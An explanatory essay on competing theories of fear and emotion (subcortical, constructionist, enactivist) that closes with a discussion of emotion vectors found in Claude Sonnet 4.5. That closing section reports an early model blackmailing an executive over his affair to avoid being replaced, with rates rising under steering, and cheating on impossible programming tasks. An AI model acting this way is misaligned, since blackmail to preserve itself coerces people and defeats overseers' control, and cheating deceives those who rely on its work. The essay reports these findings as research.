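- Threatening pictures can activate the amygdala and the body when people see them too briefly to notice, and those people report no fear.
- The same happens in people with blindsight.
- People with damage to the amygdala can still feel afraid.

Together these findings make it unlikely that the amygdala produces felt fear by itself, but none shows that a strongly active subcortical circuit produces no feeling. Weak correlations are compatible with a common cause, as they were for scowling and blood pressure. A barely seen picture may activate the circuit too weakly to produce a feeling. The panic of patients such as S.M., who lack a working amygdala, could come from circuits in the brainstem, as Panksepp would expect.

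Panksepp believed that subcortical systems give an animal "experience without knowing", so that it feels something but cannot reflect on the feeling. LeDoux and Brown reply that they find it hard to imagine an experience that its owner is unaware of, and harder to test for one. Barrett attributes a stronger claim to Panksepp, that animals are aware of being fearful. Evidence that rats cannot think about their emotions would not refute Panksepp's more modest claim about raw feeling.

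The most direct evidence on this question comes from people who report what they feel when doctors stimulate their brains, but these people have a cortex and have already learned emotion concepts. If a patient suddenly feels terror when a current reaches her midbrain, the subcortical circuit may be producing the terror itself, or her cortex may be interpreting a pounding heart and an urge to run. Panksepp notes that patients typically can't give a reason for such feelings. This is slightly difficult for Barrett's theory because nothing in the room should lead the patient's brain to predict danger, though her brain could still use the concept of fear to explain the signals from her body.

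Panksepp quotes the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio on patients who have lost the whole insula, a region of the cortex, on both sides. They still feel pain and pleasure, complain of boredom and get annoyed when people refuse their requests. This is strong evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that bodily feelings depend on the insula. But these patients keep much of the rest of their cortex, and they had years to learn the concept of annoyance.

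Children born with very little cortex are closer to the case Panksepp needs. Some of them smile, laugh and cry in response to what happens around them. The neuroscientist Björn Merker cited such children, along with rats that had lost their cortex, to argue that consciousness does not require a cortex. LeDoux (2022) replies in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that Merker's evidence concerns being awake and responsive, which is different from having an inner experience. Many people who have cared for such a child would find it hard to believe that the child feels nothing, but a smile is not enough to show whether they are right. Verbal reports cannot help either, because people with almost no cortex cannot give them.

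Berridge thinks LeDoux applies a double standard by demanding proof that animals have feelings while accepting other people's word for theirs. LeDoux replies that all healthy people have the same kind of brain, and that they can report conscious states in words but not unconscious ones. This is a good reason to be more confident about people's feelings than about animals', but it does not justify treating animals as unfeeling until someone proves otherwise. LeDoux now says some animals probably have conscious experiences, though unlike ours.

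### Puffs of air in people and mice

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, compared an unpleasant state in people and mice by blowing short puffs of air at the eye. Both species blinked at once, then kept the eye partly closed for longer. Ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them, left the blink intact but reduced the longer closure. People on ketamine still noticed the puffs but largely stopped finding them unpleasant. In mice, the longer closure built up over a series of puffs and outlasted it. The mice also became less interested in rewards for a time, so the effect of the puffs was not limited to the eyelids.

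The researchers recorded brain activity in people with epilepsy, using electrodes already in place for medical reasons. In mice, they recorded many thousands of single neurons. In both species, a brief, fast signal spread widely through the brain, followed by slower, longer-lasting activity. In mice, the brief responses were mainly subcortical, while the lasting ones were mainly in the frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus, a subcortical structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. Ketamine shortened the lasting activity in both species but did not affect the fast signal.

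Kauvar and colleagues could reproduce the effect in mice by changing one number in a model, the time constant τ, which sets how slowly activity fades. In a simplified version, the fraction of a response that remains after t seconds is

e^(−t/τ).

Suppose eight puffs arrive five seconds apart. If τ is ten seconds, 61 per cent of the activity remains when the next puff arrives, and by the eighth puff the total is about 2.5 times the response to a single puff. If ketamine reduces τ to two seconds, only 8 per cent remains when the next puff arrives, and the total never rises above about 1.1 times the single response. A brain in which activity fades too quickly can therefore register every puff without building a lasting state.

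When researchers inhibited the part of the thalamus that passes touch signals from the eye to the cortex, the longer eye closure that mice showed after air puffs shrank relative to the blink. This counts against the view that an emotional state stays below the cortex. But it does not favour Barrett, because a state can depend on the cortex without depending on an emotion concept. Mice have a cortex, but nobody had taught these mice a word for the state the puffs caused.

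The human recordings are weaker evidence than the mouse recordings. Fourteen patients received comparable doses of ketamine, but the researchers analysed brain activity in only seven, chosen because the drug had reduced their longer eye closure and the effect had then worn off. The recordings therefore show what happens in the brain when ketamine has this effect, but not how often it does. The researchers also recorded little from the amygdala. In mice, ketamine also shortened the lasting response to a harmless tone, so it does not act only on emotion.

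In *Esr1+ hypothalamic-habenula neurons shape aversive states*, researchers used light to activate a pathway in mice from the hypothalamus to the habenula, another small subcortical structure. This was enough to produce a persistent aversive state. The researchers also looked for signs of that state in recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which has no known direct input from the habenula. A small group of subcortical cells can apparently start an unpleasant state that much of the brain then helps to maintain.

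### Is it fear, or just unpleasant?

Constructionists can accept nearly all of this. Barrett thinks that all vertebrates may have affect, so she can agree that a mouse feels bad after a series of puffs, or that a rat feels bad when a current reaches its periaqueductal grey, while denying that either animal feels fear. Birch argues that an animal that feels bad has an interest in avoiding the experience, whatever we call it.

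Panksepp's evidence is weakest here, as he partly admits. He writes that experiments on reward and punishment show only whether an animal's feelings are positive or negative, and that finding out which feeling it has is much harder. He adds that animals can tell some kinds of pleasant stimulation apart, and that drugs affect the seven systems differently. Both findings suggest that these states differ in more than being good or bad, but they do not show that FEAR and RAGE feel different to a rat in the way that fear and anger feel different to us.

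Researchers could test whether rats detect anything more specific than unpleasantness by training them to press one lever when a current activates the FEAR system and another when it activates RAGE. They could then stop the stimulation and expose the rats to the smell of a cat, or to a rival. If the rats pressed the FEAR lever for the cat and the RAGE lever for the rival, they would be detecting something more specific, without having learned any human emotion word. Barrett could say that they had recognised an urge to run or attack. But if one inherited system set off an unpleasant state, an urge to run and a racing heart together, that would be much of what most people mean by fear.

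LeDoux's position also supports Barrett's only in part. He agrees with her that the brain assembles felt fear from concepts and memories, and he points out that people can be afraid of hunger, disease or losing a job, which no single defensive circuit could explain. But he places himself between Barrett and the basic emotion theorists because he thinks arousal and valence depend partly on which survival circuit is active. If he is right, Barrett's theory could be correct that people need concepts to feel fear but wrong that no mechanism specific to threats helps to produce it.

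Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to use the word "fear". Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, wants to use it for the state that motivates an animal to protect itself, whether or not the animal feels anything, while LeDoux wants to reserve it for the feeling. They could therefore disagree about whether a mouse is afraid even if they agreed about everything happening in its brain.

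Barrett and Panksepp make different predictions about what emotion concepts do. Barrett expects an emotion concept to change how the body and brain respond, not only how a person interprets an inherited response. Panksepp accepted that learning and thought regulate the emotional systems he described, but he expected those systems to keep operating underneath. Researchers could compare how people respond to a sudden threat that leaves no time to think and to an ambiguous threat that develops slowly. If people with very different concepts of fear responded alike to the sudden threat but differently to the slow one, Panksepp would be right about how fear starts and Barrett about what people then make of it. If their responses differed from the start in ways their concepts predicted, it would be much harder to argue that the inherited circuit produces the fear and the concept only elaborates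 it.

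## Does the theory neglect the living body and its surroundings?

Panksepp and Barrett disagree about how the brain produces fear, but enactivists reject their shared assumption that the brain produces it. In the enactivists' view, a mind consists in a living creature's active dealings with its surroundings, not in models of the world inside its brain. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in 1991, and the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti has applied it to emotion.

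Colombetti (2010), in *Enaction, sense-making and emotion*, illustrates the enactive approach with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium has to keep renewing itself to stay alive, so sugar is good for it and a lack of sugar is bad. Because it can also regulate itself, some concentrations are better for it than others. Enactivists call this sense-making. The sugar matters to the bacterium because of how it lives, without first having to be interpreted.

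The charge that Barrett neglects the body is surprising, because she thinks that brains predict in order to regulate bodies. Colombetti first criticised Barrett's older conceptual act theory, in which feelings came before concepts, so the current theory may escape some of Colombetti's objections.

### A third option

*From Affect Programs to Dynamical Discrete Emotions* (Colombetti, 2009) argues that basic emotion theorists and constructionists both misdescribe emotion. In Ekman's theory, affect programs store instructions that direct the face, heart and limbs when triggered. To explain why angry people behave in such different ways, he allowed experience to add new instructions. Colombetti accepts that this can work, but thinks it makes the programs needlessly complicated. Ekman later called the program a metaphor, and Colombetti notes that his view would fit hers if he gave up the idea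 of a central store of instructions.

Her argument against constructionists concerns how anyone could apply a category such as anger:

1. People apply the category to some episodes and not to others.
2. They can do this only if those episodes already have coherent features that match it.
3. Therefore the coherence comes from the organism and not from the category.

This is close to the question of what a father is naming when he tells his daughter she is scared. The argument shows that people need some basis for recognising an emotion, but not that the basis must be a pattern in the body. They could recognise anger partly from the situation, such as a recent insult, even if the bodily states of angry people had little in common.

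Colombetti proposes that discrete emotions are recurrent, self-organising patterns of brain, body and behaviour. She compares them to the regular rolls that form at a certain point in a pan of liquid heated from below. Interactions among the molecules produce the rolls, which then carry the molecules along. No single molecule controls the others, and the heat does not determine where each one goes.

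### One episode of anger

Suppose a colleague tells a woman in a meeting that her report is careless. Her jaw tightens, and she stops listening to anyone else. The tension makes his next remark sound worse, which makes her tenser. He sees her expression and raises his voice. Dynamical theorists say these processes are coupled, because each keeps changing the others, even across two people. The psychologist Marc Lewis, whose work Colombetti draws on, describes how such a disturbance grows through positive feedback and then steadies through negative feedback, within seconds or minutes.

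An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system tends to move. An invented equation shows how one works. Let x be how angry the woman is, from 0 for calm to 1 for furious, and suppose that x changes at the rate

x(x − 0.3)(1 − x).

The rate is negative between 0 and 0.3, so she calms down, and positive between 0.3 and 1, so she gets angrier. Calm and fury are both attractors. A remark that takes her from 0 to 0.2 has no lasting effect, but one that takes her to 0.4 eventually leaves her furious. If her colleague then apologises and brings her down from 1 to 0.6, her anger builds up again. Tiredness might lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1, and then even the milder remark would eventually make her furious.

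Soft assembly means that a pattern can form from different parts on different occasions, with no single part being essential. The woman may sit still in the meeting with a fixed smile while her heart pounds, though she might shout when she is with her brother. On Colombetti's account, both responses can be anger if the processes involved draw one another towards the same region of possible states.

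Colombetti admits that researchers have no detailed quantitative models of particular emotions. The equation above isn't one, because it reduces anger to a single number. Using a single number assumes that the woman's face, heart and thoughts settle together, which is what Colombetti's critics want her to show.

Some of her best evidence comes from infants' faces. The psychologist Linda Camras found that babies of five to seven months raised their brows more at attractive toys held above eye level than below it, though both presumably interested them equally. Because the facial muscles work together, raising the brows to see better can produce a "surprised" face without surprise. This is good evidence that a facial pattern can form without an emotion program, but it does not show that the face, heart and behaviour form a pattern in anger.

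### The exchange of 2009

In *Do discrete emotions exist?*, a reply in the same journal issue, Barrett, Gendron and Huang (2009) agreed that something like a dynamical approach was promising and said that it resembled their own work. They rejected Colombetti's version because nobody had verified the coherent patterns it was meant to explain. For the same reason, they dismissed the complaint that constructionists could not explain how such patterns arise.

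They also said that the brain categorises all the time, without waiting for a coherent episode, and that a word can unite a category whose episodes share no regularity. This answers the assumption that a pattern must already exist to prompt the categorising, but it leaves open what makes an episode anger rather than fear.

Barrett and colleagues asked Colombetti a similar question. A rat facing a threat may freeze, retreat or kick up its bedding, so what makes all of these fear? They added that electrically stimulating a single brain site can have different effects depending on the setting and the animal's temperament. This weakens any theory in which a site triggers a fixed emotion, but it fits Colombetti's view that the surroundings help shape the pattern.

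In *Reply to Barrett, Gendron & Huang*, Colombetti (2009) said that she had not tried to explain why English speakers call all these things fear, or to find patterns that correspond to English words. Much of the evidence on variation therefore does not count against her view. But if her patterns need not correspond to anger or fear, finding them would not show that anger and fear are discrete emotions.

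Colombetti also found that the reply used "categorization" in two senses. One was the brain's continuous processing of signals, which she does not dispute but would describe differently. The other was the use of knowledge about emotion, and she thought it too radical to say that nobody can experience a specific emotion without using such knowledge. Critics later found a similar ambiguity in Barrett's use of "concept".

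### Does the body mean anything before the brain interprets it?

In her later work, Colombetti accuses emotion theorists of "corporeal impersonalism", the assumption that the body contributes only meaningless stirrings that some other faculty must interpret. Her main example is the adrenaline experiment by Schachter and Singer, who thought that people need an explanation for their arousal before it becomes an emotion. She replies that unexplained arousal need not feel neutral, since people often wake up depressed or energetic without knowing why. Someone who knows that alcohol has made her euphoric is still euphoric. In two studies from 1979, people with unexplained arousal tended to feel bad.

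These examples count against Schachter and Singer, but much less against Barrett, because constructionists would call the bad feeling "affect". A case from Damasio is harder for them to explain. When an electrode stimulated part of a woman's brainstem, she looked sad, then sobbed and felt awful, and could not say why. All of this stopped when the current stopped. This looks like sadness and not just unpleasantness, but a learned concept could have shaped the feeling, as with Panksepp's patients. The current also entered through the brain, so it did not act on the body alone.

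Colombetti illustrates what she thinks is missing with the example of a job candidate whose breath is short and whose fingers shake. These changes are part of how the questions come to seem threatening, not something the candidate notices after judging the interview threatening. *The Feeling Body* (Colombetti and Thompson, 2008) had made the general claim that bodily events are part of evaluating a situation and not just effects of the evaluation. Barrett's current theory, in which preparing the body helps to create the experience, comes close to this.

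Colombetti also objects to describing affect along too few dimensions. *Appraising Valence* argues that dividing emotions into positive and negative opposites is too crude to capture the richness of everyday emotion. Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette after promising herself to stop. If her pleasure scores +3 and her dismay −3, the total is 0, the same as for someone who feels nothing. Barrett's group answered part of this objection in 2009, saying that many different neural states might underlie a pleasant feeling. A two-number summary need not be a complete account of affect, but researchers who record only that summary will miss the smoker's conflict.

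Colombetti's own conception of affect is far broader. In her 2014 book *The Feeling Body*, she describes being affected as "a lack of indifference" to one's existence (quoted in Seniuk's 2015 review). This captures something that pleasantness and arousal leave out, since a creature has to care about something before events can please or distress it. But every living thing lacks indifference in this sense all the time, so the idea alone cannot distinguish a frightened person from a sleepy one.

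Colombetti's remaining objection is that, in constructionist accounts, meaning arises only when the brain categorises. She says that a bacterium makes sense of sugar, while Barrett has said that all living creatures categorise. If telling sugar from its absence counts as categorising, they are describing the same behaviour in different words. DeLancey, in a review of *The Feeling Body*, asks why enactivists describe bacteria and sponges in the rich vocabulary that psychologists use for people, a question one could also ask Barrett.

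### Basic emotions without mental content

Other enactivists want to keep basic emotions. Hutto, Robertson and Kirchhoff (2018), in *A New, Better BET*, propose a version of basic emotion theory in which basic emotions have no mental content. On their view, a basic emotion, unlike the belief that a snake is nearby, doesn't represent the world as being a certain way. It consists in the activity of the whole organism, so an affect program needn't be a set of instructions in the brain.

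Hutto and colleagues are partly defending the idea of basic emotions against Colombetti, who would drop it altogether. She points out that Ekman and Wallace Friesen settled on six emotions because they could not find enough suitable photographs of others. Hutto and colleagues answer that a poor list does not discredit the distinction between basic and other emotions. Even if every emotion had evolved features, some could also have content, just as ordinary Coca-Cola contains sugar and Coca-Cola Zero does not. Anger at an insult, for example, has content because it no longer makes sense once a person learns that nobody insulted her. They think that people acquire content through social and cultural practices, but acknowledge that the explanation of how this happens is unfinished.

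A critic may say that an emotion without content is only a reflex. Hutto and colleagues respond that a simple mind need not work like a blind mechanism, and they use the *Sphex* wasp as an example. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks again. One observer repeated this 40 times, and writers have since used the story to argue that insects are simple machines. But later research found that some of these wasps do change their routine.

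The wasps show that insects can be flexible, but not that they do without representations. A wasp might change her routine because she keeps track of where the cricket is. Mistakes are also hard to explain without representations. A man who jumps away from a plastic snake seems to be wrong about the snake. Hutto and colleagues compare basic emotions to stroking a surface for pleasure, which works with some surfaces and not others, whatever anyone judges. The comparison explains how a response can succeed or fail, but not how it can be mistaken about its object.

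If they are right, a person can be afraid without representing anything as a threat. That would contradict Barrett's claim that fear requires a concept, at least where she defines a concept as a representation of a category. They offer no experiment to show that such fear is possible, and say that philosophical frameworks do not immediately generate testable models.

### Does the brain still do all the constructing?

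Constructionists now give the body and its surroundings a larger role. Barrett and Lida describe the brain as in continual "dynamic conversation" with both to use energy efficiently, and they list dynamical systems theory among their influences. MacCormack and Lindquist (2016) call emotions bodily, conceptual and situated, and say that signals from the body update the brain's interpretations.

This answers the charge that the theory treats the body only as raw material, but the brain still has the larger role. According to the University of Padua's *How do we construct emotions?*, a summary of a chapter that Barrett co-wrote, the brain's predictions about the body produce emotional experience if they are confirmed. On this account, the body's part is to confirm or disconfirm the predictions, while enactivists want a theory in which it also helps form them.

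These critics also claim that the body is part of an emotion and not only a cause of it, as flour is part of bread while the oven only helps to make it. Barrett's position on this is less clear than they suppose. The relational realism that she and Lida defend counts signals in the body, such as those from a pounding heart, as part of what fear is. She can therefore count the body as part of fear and still hold that the brain puts fear together.

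Spinal injuries cut off many of the body's signals, so they can show how much emotion depends on the body, but not whether the body is a part of emotion or a cause of it. Colombetti and Thompson cite two studies for the claim that people with injuries higher on the spine have weaker feelings. They explain the feelings that remain by the face, the vagus nerve and the bloodstream, which still connect body and brain. But one of the two research teams concluded that feedback from the body can strengthen an emotional experience without being necessary for it. Weaker feelings would not favour enactivism over Barrett's theory either, since a brain that receives fewer signals has less to confirm its predictions.

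### How could researchers tell a pattern from a category?

DeLancey could think of no test that would separate Colombetti's view from basic emotion theory. He contrasts her view with the enactive theory of vision, which predicts that another sense can become somewhat like sight if it responds to a person's movements in similar ways. Her view is no easier to separate from Barrett's. Both predict that emotions vary with context, and finding an attractor would not show which is right, because a brain's predictions could settle into attractors just as a whole organism might.

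Showing that recurring patterns fail to match people's emotion words, as Azari and colleagues found with heart recordings, would not help either, because Colombetti does not expect a match. She thinks the parts of an episode can hold one another together before anyone has a concept of the emotion, whereas Barrett thinks only the category unites episodes as instances of anger.

Colombetti cites research by Alan Fogel and colleagues, who found that from the second month babies smile differently in different situations. Between six and twelve months, they are more likely to raise their cheeks when smiling during tickling than during peekaboo. Babies show these patterns without having emotion words, but the patterns are only in the face. Barrett's group accepts that babies learn such regularities and denies only that emotion categories are based on them.

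A stronger test would be to disturb one part of an episode and observe the others. Researchers could hold a toy out of a baby's reach on some days and gently hold her arms on others, recording her face, voice, movements and heart. Midway through, they could give her a dummy to make crying difficult. If the parts are coupled, the others should shift to make up for the missing cry, and the episode should return to much the same course, whichever obstacle she faces. If they are only loosely related, the crying should stop without changing the rest. The researchers would need to repeat this when she was hungry or tired, to rule out a pattern common to all distress.

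Colombetti's view would gain support if a baby too young to have a concept of anger showed a pattern of movements and bodily changes specific to obstruction, whereas Barrett's would gain support if the pattern appeared only as children learned the concept. Colombetti would have to say in advance which responses count as the same pattern, because if no component is essential, almost any set of responses could count.

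## Can the theory be used to judge whether a language model has emotions?

Barrett and the enactivists disagree about what the body contributes to emotion, but a language model has no body. It is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People write a lot about fear, anger and joy, so the program has plenty of material for learning emotion concepts. But it has no heart rate or energy use to regulate, so it has no bodily signals for those concepts to predict or interpret. On a simple reading of Barrett's theory, learning about fear from text would therefore not be enough to make a language model afraid.

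Birch (2023), in *Constructionist theories of emotion beyond the human case*, doubts that other animals have the abstract concepts the theory requires. A language model may have these concepts, since text is an excellent source of them, but unlike a mouse, it has no body.

### What would a machine need?

Barrett leaves open the possibility that machines could have emotions. Asked after a talk how someone might build a humanlike robot, she said it would need something like a body, though not necessarily a physical one. It would have to keep several systems in balance by anticipating their needs, as a brain does in allostasis. She called this necessary but not sufficient. She mentioned degeneracy as a reason for caution about requiring flesh, since engineers might find a substitute. If she is right, today's language models lack emotions because of how companies build them, not because they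 are machines.

Barrett added that a brain may not need its body forever. People can feel pain in a limb they have lost, because the brain can recreate the signals that once came from it. A language model never had a body, but it learned from writers who did, and perhaps their descriptions could stand in for the missing signals. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, reporting that language models differed substantially from the human average in how they related beauty and arousal to bodily sensations. The models may differ because people cannot put some of these sensations precisely into words, so text does not contain them.

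*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) applies Barrett's theory to artificial agents that receive interoceptive signals, form emotion categories and communicate about them in symbols. But for Barrett, receiving these signals would not be enough unless the agent also had something to keep in balance.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

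Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a detailed study of emotion concepts in a language model in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which dates from September 2025. They looked for emotion vectors, directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. They used a list of 171 emotion words and built the vector for "afraid" as follows:

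1. They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who is afraid, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the word "afraid" or a direct synonym.
2. They recorded the model's activity on each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. They averaged this activity over the 1,200 stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
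4. They removed the main patterns of variation that they had found in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. In one message, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" vector became more active.

To find out whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data in spreadsheets scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile"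 vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

They then added a vector to the model's activity while it processed half of the activities, a method known as steering. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo formula, an activity that gains 212 points on an equally matched rival would win about 77 per cent of the time:

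1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−212/400)) ≈ 0.77.

Steering also changed more serious behaviour, such as blackmail. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant and learns that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects do not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

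Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns of behaviour "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not imply that the model experiences emotion. They also notice a resemblance to the theory of constructed emotion, because the model learned its concepts from language and culture and has no evolved circuitry for emotion.

### Is there a lasting emotional state?

A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity in the model that maintained an emotional state in this way. The vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character, or the Assistant, the character that Anthropic trains the model to play.

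To look for something more lasting, they trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters had a stated emotion but often hid it or talked about something else. Choosing among 15 emotions, the classifier was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it picked out had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

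This does not rule out a lasting state. A language model's attention mechanism gives it access to earlier parts of a conversation, so the model could retrieve the Assistant's emotion when needed without keeping it active in between.

### Do other models have such vectors?

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. The main axis of variation among its emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A second axis correlated with arousal at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude, but this result held only for the full set of 171 emotions and in the later layers of the network, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

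The replication suggests that a model can acquire this structure just by learning to predict text. But Hollowell also used stories written by Claude, so the vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it. Hollowell did not test steering, so the replication provides no evidence that the vectors affect what Gemma does.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) draws on Anthropic's technical report on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to ask whether the vectors track emotions or the situations that provoke them. This is hard to tell because the vectors are extracted from stories, and most stories about frightened characters are also about danger.

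### Does consistency count against emotion?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the vectors represent the meanings of emotion words and are not emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree about the vectors, so the two groups differ mainly over whether to call the model's behaviour "functional emotions". But part of Goldenberg and Gross's reasoning comes directly from the dispute over Barrett's theory:

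1. In people, instances of the same emotion vary in brain activity and have no consistent signature.
2. Claude has a consistent vector for each emotion.
3. Therefore the vectors are more likely to be learned concepts than emotions.

The claim about people is less settled than Goldenberg and Gross suggest. They cite the meta-analysis in which Lindquist and colleagues found no brain region specific to one emotion. But an emotion vector is a pattern spread across the language model's activity, so it is more comparable to a pattern across the whole brain. Wager and colleagues used such patterns to distinguish emotions far better than chance. To repeat Lindquist's test on Claude, researchers would have to look for a part of the network that responds only to fear.

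The claim about Claude is also doubtful, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Barrett says of brain imaging that an average pattern need not match any of the episodes behind it, and the same is true here. Suppose the activity for each fear story consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 5 that is peculiar to that story and unrelated to the others. The similarity between any two stories, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, is then only

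1 ÷ (1 + 5²) ≈ 0.04.

Averaging 1,200 stories shrinks the peculiar part to 5 ÷ √1,200, or about 0.14, so the similarity between the average and the shared part is

1 ÷ √(1 + 0.14²) ≈ 0.99.

Researchers could therefore extract a clear fear vector from stories that had almost nothing in common. The steering experiments show that what the stories share has effects, but they don't show that it makes up most of what happens on any one occasion. To compare Claude with people, researchers would need to measure how much the stories vary around each average.

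Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. If human fear can arise from many sets of neurons, a system that always produced fear in the same way would be unlike us, but it could still be afraid. Goldenberg and Gross accept that a crowd can have a collective emotion, so they can hardly require an emotion to involve human patterns of brain activity. Consistency is not a sign of a concept on Barrett's view either, because the brain assembles concepts anew each time.

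A better reason to accept their conclusion is that the "afraid" vector becomes active when a user reports that someone is breaking into their apartment, although nobody is threatening the Assistant. A reader can likewise understand a character's fear without being afraid. This is the distinction Adolphs draws between an emotion concept and an emotion state.

### Does an emotion have to reorganise processing?

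Goldenberg and Gross also make an argument that would hold even if every human fear involved exactly the same neurons. They say an emotion reorganises how the whole system works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats, favours some memories over others and motivates escape, and these changes last long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They argue that Claude performs a computation with the same fixed structure for each token, so an emotion vector influences the output only in the same way as any other feature of the context.

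A fixed structure does not by itself rule out reorganisation. In the first seconds of a fright, the activity of a person's neurons changes, but the connections between them hardly do. A language model can likewise give the same word more or less weight depending on the context. It cannot use less computation on a single token, but a model that reasons in writing can vary how long it reasons before it acts, and researchers could treat that length as a measure of decision speed.

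Some of the steering results suggest that the vectors affect the model's strategy as well as its tone. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it. In one case it cheated with no sign of desperation in its writing. Strengthening the "angry" vector a little made blackmail more common, but strengthening it further made blackmail less common, apparently because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage.

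These results are evidence against the idea that the vectors only make the model use emotional words. But the researchers did not measure attention or speed. They also kept the vectors active artificially, so the experiments do not show that the model would sustain such a state by itself. In Nautilus' *Does your chatbot need a therapist*, a researcher describes making a language model "sad" and finding that it then completed sentences with more negative words, as sad people do. The researcher acknowledges that the model may have recognised the experiment and given the expected responses.

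The requirement that the changes persist is harder for Claude to meet. Sofroniew and colleagues found that context can carry over. In one test, a user said that his marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector remained more active during the party description if the marriage had been going well. But a party means something different in an unhappy marriage, so the model may only have been interpreting the description correctly.

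A better test would use an unrelated task. Early in a long conversation, researchers could threaten to replace the Assistant. They could then ask it to plan a delivery route, and measure which information it uses, how long it reasons and what risks it takes. In a comparison condition, the model would read about a threat to someone else. If these measures changed only when the Assistant was threatened, and the change faded after the researchers withdrew the threat, the results would provide much of the evidence Goldenberg and Gross ask for.

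### How the verdict depends on the theory

Goldenberg and Gross borrow evidence from constructionists but do not share Barrett's emphasis on the body. They say that lacking bodily arousal, facial expressions or conscious feeling does not rule out a machine having emotions. Other theories of emotion set different requirements, which the table applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table uses two readings of "concept". The thick reading is a folk concept, such as English speakers' concept of fear, and the thin reading is any grouping of past events that guides the next action.

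| View | What an emotion requires | Verdict on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Contested premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's theory, thick reading | A folk concept that the brain uses to predict and interpret bodily signals | It probably has the concept, but not the emotion | Emotion requires something like a body |
| Barrett's theory, thin reading | A grouping made for the occasion, which prepares the body to act | It makes such groupings, but they prepare text | Preparing a reply is not a form of allostasis |
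| Functionalism | A state with the typical causes and effects of an emotion | Undecided, since it shows some of the effects | The vectors belong to a state of the Assistant and do not just represent emotions |
| Subcortical theories | Inherited circuits like those of other mammals | No emotion | An artificial system could not do the same job |
| Enactivism | A living body that has to keep itself going | No emotion | Nothing can matter to a system that is not alive |

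On the thick reading, there is better evidence that Claude has emotion concepts than that any non-human animal does. The study also fits the thin reading, since Barrett and Miller treat a category as a passing event, and the activity of Claude's vectors also rises and falls with the situation. Their activity just before the Assistant starts to reply predicts the emotional content of the reply (r = 0.87). The lack of a persistent state is therefore less of a problem under Barrett's theory than under that of Adolphs, who lists persistence among the typical features of emotion.

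On either reading, the answer depends on the body. In one programming session, the "desperate" vector became active as the model registered that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to finish. The token supply was limited, like the energy that a brain has to manage, but the model was reading a number, and running out would have ended the session without damaging anything the model needed to maintain.

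Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, disputes the premise that emotion requires a body. He argues, based on how people regulate their emotions, that anger requires neither bodily changes nor feelings, and that a machine with general intelligence could be angry by making the right judgements. People can calm their bodies and remain angry, but those bodies have been angry before, so the example does not show that a system without a body could be angry.

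The neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends a functional use of the word "emotion" in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it experiences remembering. Rust suggests that Claude has "emotion equivalents" in the same sense, which often help it solve problems but sometimes lead it astray. This is a reasonable way to talk, but a laptop does store information, while Goldenberg and Gross dispute whether Claude's vectors function as emotions.

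The evidence that a language model has emotions is mixed by Adolphs's criteria. The "terrified" vector activates more strongly as a danger grows, and many different situations can activate it. The "desperate" vector can lead to cheating in one setting and blackmail in another. But the danger in the Tylenol example is to the user, and a functionalist would need evidence of a state that responds to what happens to the Assistant and then coordinates the Assistant's behavior.

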